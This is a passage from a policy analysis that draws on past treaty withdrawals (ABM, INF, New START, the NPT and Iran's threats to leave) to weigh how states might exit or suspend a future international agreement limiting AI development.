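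The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Two days later the United States broke ground on silos for interceptor missiles in Alaska. Joyner notes in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* that Bush named no specific extraordinary event, although the ABM Treaty's exit clause was almost identical to the NPT's. No government, including Russia's, disputed his reasons or his right to leave.

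Russia responded on 14 June 2002 by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have eliminated land-based missiles with several warheads. This had little immediate effect because START II had never entered into force. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American exit.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and suspended its obligations the same day, as the law of treaties allows when the other party commits a serious breach. The United States tested a missile of the banned range on 18 August, 16 days after the treaty ended. The Pentagon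 had said in March that it would start making parts, so the notice period delayed the test but did not stop the United States from preparing for it.

New START, signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, he promised to respect the warhead limit. Without inspections or data, the United States couldn't be sure he kept that promise, and the State Department later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit in parts of 2024.

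None of these moves brought sanctions of its own. The other party could only stop complying too, which in an AI agreement would mean joining a race. Unlike North Korea, Russia suspended its participation without ever giving notice of withdrawal, so a penalty that depended on notice would not have applied to it. It also had little reason to leave a treaty due to expire within three years. If an AI agreement had a fixed term, its members could also suspend their participation and wait for it to expire.

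The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of violating it, whereas North Korea was itself the accused when it left the NPT in 2003. If the American accusation was right, Russia was cheating but wanted to stay in the treaty because it still bound the United States. Automatic penalties for leaving an AI agreement could therefore fall on a state that left because another member was cheating. Drafters could avoid this by letting members suspend their own limits once inspectors confirm a breach, though that would require a body able to make such a finding against a great power.

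Countries outside each treaty contributed to both American exits. Bush's "rogue" states had never signed the ABM Treaty, and President Trump complained that China was building missiles that the INF Treaty barred the United States from having. These cases resemble Finke's scenario of an outsider catching up, which therefore has better historical support than North Korea's exit alone would suggest.

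The two American exits are weaker evidence that a great power would wait out the notice period under an AI agreement. The United States installed its first missile interceptor in Alaska in July 2004, two and a half years after Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The six-month notice period made little difference to such a slow project, and the interceptors gave the United States no decisive advantage.

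### Companies with something to sell

North Korea's reactor belonged to the state and earned almost nothing, whereas private companies own most of the capability that an AI agreement would restrict. A model too powerful for the agreement might also be very profitable. Finke says AI combines the extinction risk of nuclear weapons with the kind of lost income that makes environmental agreements unpopular.

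States do leave treaties for commercial reasons. Japan gave notice in December 2018 that it was leaving the international whaling convention, waited out the six-month notice period, and resumed commercial whaling on 1 July 2019, the day after its exit took effect. Few Japanese companies had much money at stake, whereas AI companies would have a great deal. Finke expects them to push hard to relax limits whether or not the danger has passed, and he adds that a fixed expiry date would give them an obvious time to lobby.

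Commercial interests can also keep a country in a treaty. An American company that trained a forbidden model after a US exit would want to sell it in Europe and Asia. The remaining members could ban such models from their markets without a Security Council vote, which would remove much of the commercial gain from leaving. North Korea had no exports that would have made a similar threat worthwhile. But a ban would do little to deter an exit for military reasons, and a government might decide that its home market was large enough.

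### Iran's threat to leave

Iran shows what a state can get from the exit clause without using it. Joyner describes how Iranian officials were already questioning the country's NPT membership before the 2015 nuclear deal. After the United States quit that deal in 2018, they repeatedly threatened to leave the treaty. *Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans 2021) recounts that in January 2020 Iran said it would withdraw if the deal's remaining members referred it to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions in August 2025, but Iran stayed in the treaty.

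Iran has stayed in the NPT through much worse. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with Russia and China opposed, to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). Ten days later Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said the decision on withdrawing from the NPT would depend on how the United States behaved. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that his terms for ending the war included the release of frozen Iranian assets and an end to the American naval blockade.

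Pressure within Iran to leave the treaty grew that autumn. Lawmakers had registered ten withdrawal proposals by the time Qatari mediators returned to Tehran, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, asked the authorities to study an exit (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026)). On 23 November a senior lawmaker said parliament would pass a withdrawal law as soon as the state decided on one (TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). The foreign ministry said the same day that it had received no such decision and that Iran remained a party (TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*).

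If Iran left the treaty, it could no longer threaten to leave, and it already has one of the main practical benefits of leaving because it has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites since June 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA has visited only the Bushehr power plant and doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the first strikes. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the agency must condemn the strikes before it can demand access to the sites (JNS's *Iran*).

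Leaving would also have drawbacks. According to Khatiri (2026) in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, one member of parliament's security committee warned that it would suggest Iran was moving towards a bomb and help other countries unite against it. Russia, which has shielded Iran at the Security Council, says it doesn't want Iran to leave (Komsomolskaya Pravda). Joyner makes the case for leaving, arguing that it would remove the main legal basis for calling Iran's nuclear programme illegal and put the country on the same footing as Israel, India and Pakistan.

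A leading AI power could make the same kind of threat to win a higher cap or a relaxation of export controls. Its threat would be stronger than Iran's, because other countries couldn't bomb it without serious consequences for themselves and would have less time to react if it left.

Another warning for drafters comes from critics in the Iranian debate, who say that information from inspections helped the attackers. ABNA's *اگر NPT جاسوسی کا ذریعہ بنے تو اس کی رکنیت پر نظرثانی* repeats the charge without offering evidence. Whether or not it is true, a similar fear would be reasonable under the MIRI draft, which sets up a chip register and permits bombing data centres. A government that felt threatened would see the register as a list of targets, and might keep its clusters off it long before considering leaving the agreement.

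ABNA also describes a bill, drafted by an Iranian professors' organisation, that would automatically take Iran out of the NPT if anyone attacked its nuclear sites. The bill avoids the need for a vote because parliament has trouble meeting after air strikes, and the drafters hope the rule will deter an attack. An AI power could pass a similar law to protect its data centres. Rivals considering sabotage would then have to weigh the risk of ending the agreement. But a hacker or a third country could also trigger the exit, and the government would lose the chance to reverse its decision, which North Korea used in 1993.

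### Would other states follow?

No state has withdrawn from the NPT since North Korea did. South Korea and Japan had the best reasons to follow, as they lie within range of its missiles and have advanced nuclear industries. An analysis on the law and policy site Just Security describes the risks they would face. South Korea's nuclear trade with the United States is governed by an agreement that requires peaceful use and stays in force until 2040. If South Korea broke it, Washington could demand its technology and materials back and impose sanctions. A Japanese nuclear test could have similar results. During the three months' notice that withdrawal requires, China could also impose sanctions, and North Korea could target South Korean nuclear scientists.

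Both countries also had an alternative to the bomb, because the United States had promised to defend them. And they could wait to build one. North Korea needed more than a decade after its first test to build a missile that could reach the American mainland, and a South Korean bomb built ten years after the North's would still deter an attack.

Some of these reasons apply to AI better than others. Dependence on a supplier would restrain countries that import their chips, much as it restrains South Korea. Alliances would also help these countries if the United States or China shared its models and its defences against cyberattack. But neither the United States nor China has anyone to protect it from the other. Waiting would also be more dangerous for them, because a late AI model might not work as a deterrent the way a late bomb does. A government that is only months behind, as China is thought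 to be, may fear that its rival's AI will speed up the rival's research until nobody can catch up. Cost discourages most countries from building a bomb, but in AI the money that new models could earn would offset part of it.

The American and Russian cases are a better guide to what the leading AI countries would do. Russia dropped START II the day after the ABM Treaty ended, and it suspended the INF Treaty as soon as the United States did. In an AI agreement built around the United States and China, each side would likewise accept limits mainly because the other did. If one left, the other would probably follow within days, while countries that depend on imported chips might well stay. Both Russian decisions were easy, though, since START II wasn't in force and Washington said Russia was already violating the INF Treaty.

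One exit can also lead to others by making them easier to justify. When governments let a weak explanation pass, the next state to leave can cite it as a precedent. Joyner argues that Iran could justify leaving the NPT at least as well as the United States justified leaving the ABM Treaty. Evans reaches a similar conclusion after comparing Iran's grounds with those of North Korea in 2003 and the United States in 2002 and 2019.

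### Would leaving endanger the state that leaves?

A North Korean bomb mainly endangers other countries. Superintelligence that nobody can control would endanger everyone, including the country that built it, so a government that expects to lose control of it has a selfish reason to stay in the agreement.

How worried the government must be depends on what it hopes to gain. Suppose success would be worth 1 unit to it and losing control would cost 10. If *p* is its estimate of the chance of losing control, leaving looks worthwhile when

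(1 − p) × 1 > p × 10

which holds for any *p* below 1/11, or about 9%. This assumes that nobody builds superintelligence if the government stays. If it believes that a rival will build it anyway, staying no longer avoids the danger, and even a very frightened government may prefer to get there first. The selfish reason to stay therefore requires a belief that the technology is dangerous and a belief that the others will hold back.

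The first government to leave will probably be one that underestimates the danger. Suppose each government able to build superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of misjudging the risk badly enough to leave, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaves is then 36% with two such governments and 67% with five. This is a reason to keep the number of capable states small, even if all of them seem responsible.

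Finke assumes that the signatories of an AI agreement would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Governments with that much fear might well sign and accept intrusive inspections, but a different government may later decide whether to leave. The United States left the ABM Treaty 30 years after signing it and the INF Treaty 32 years after, under presidents who saw the world differently from Nixon and Reagan, who had signed them.

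Shared fear doesn't guarantee limits either. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". No treaty had limited American or Russian strategic weapons since New START expired that February. The Kremlin says it offered to keep the warhead limit for another year and got no answer (VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). The United States wants any new limits to include China, and China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. A country that is behind in AI could likewise object to a cap if it thought the cap would preserve the leader's advantage.

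### One exit among about 190 members

About 190 states have stayed in the NPT. North Korea's exit is famous because the country went on to build nuclear weapons. A drafter who studies only that case will expect any state that withdraws to be cheating and in a hurry, and will overlook the dozens of members that could have built nuclear weapons and didn't try.

Even the frequency of exits is hard to state. One of about 190 members has left, but most members never wanted a bomb. Of the six that the IAEA's Board has found in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), one has left. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from under 1% to over 60%. Neither one in 190 nor one in six fits an AI agreement well, since such an agreement might have only two members whose exit could change the outcome.

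The great-power cases don't solve this problem. There are only three, the same country was responsible for two of them, and people remember them, like North Korea's exit, because a country actually left. Iran's years of threatening to leave without doing so are just as informative, but they wouldn't appear in a list of withdrawals. None of these treaties restricted something that companies wanted to sell, that could improve itself, or that a state could finish building within a notice period.
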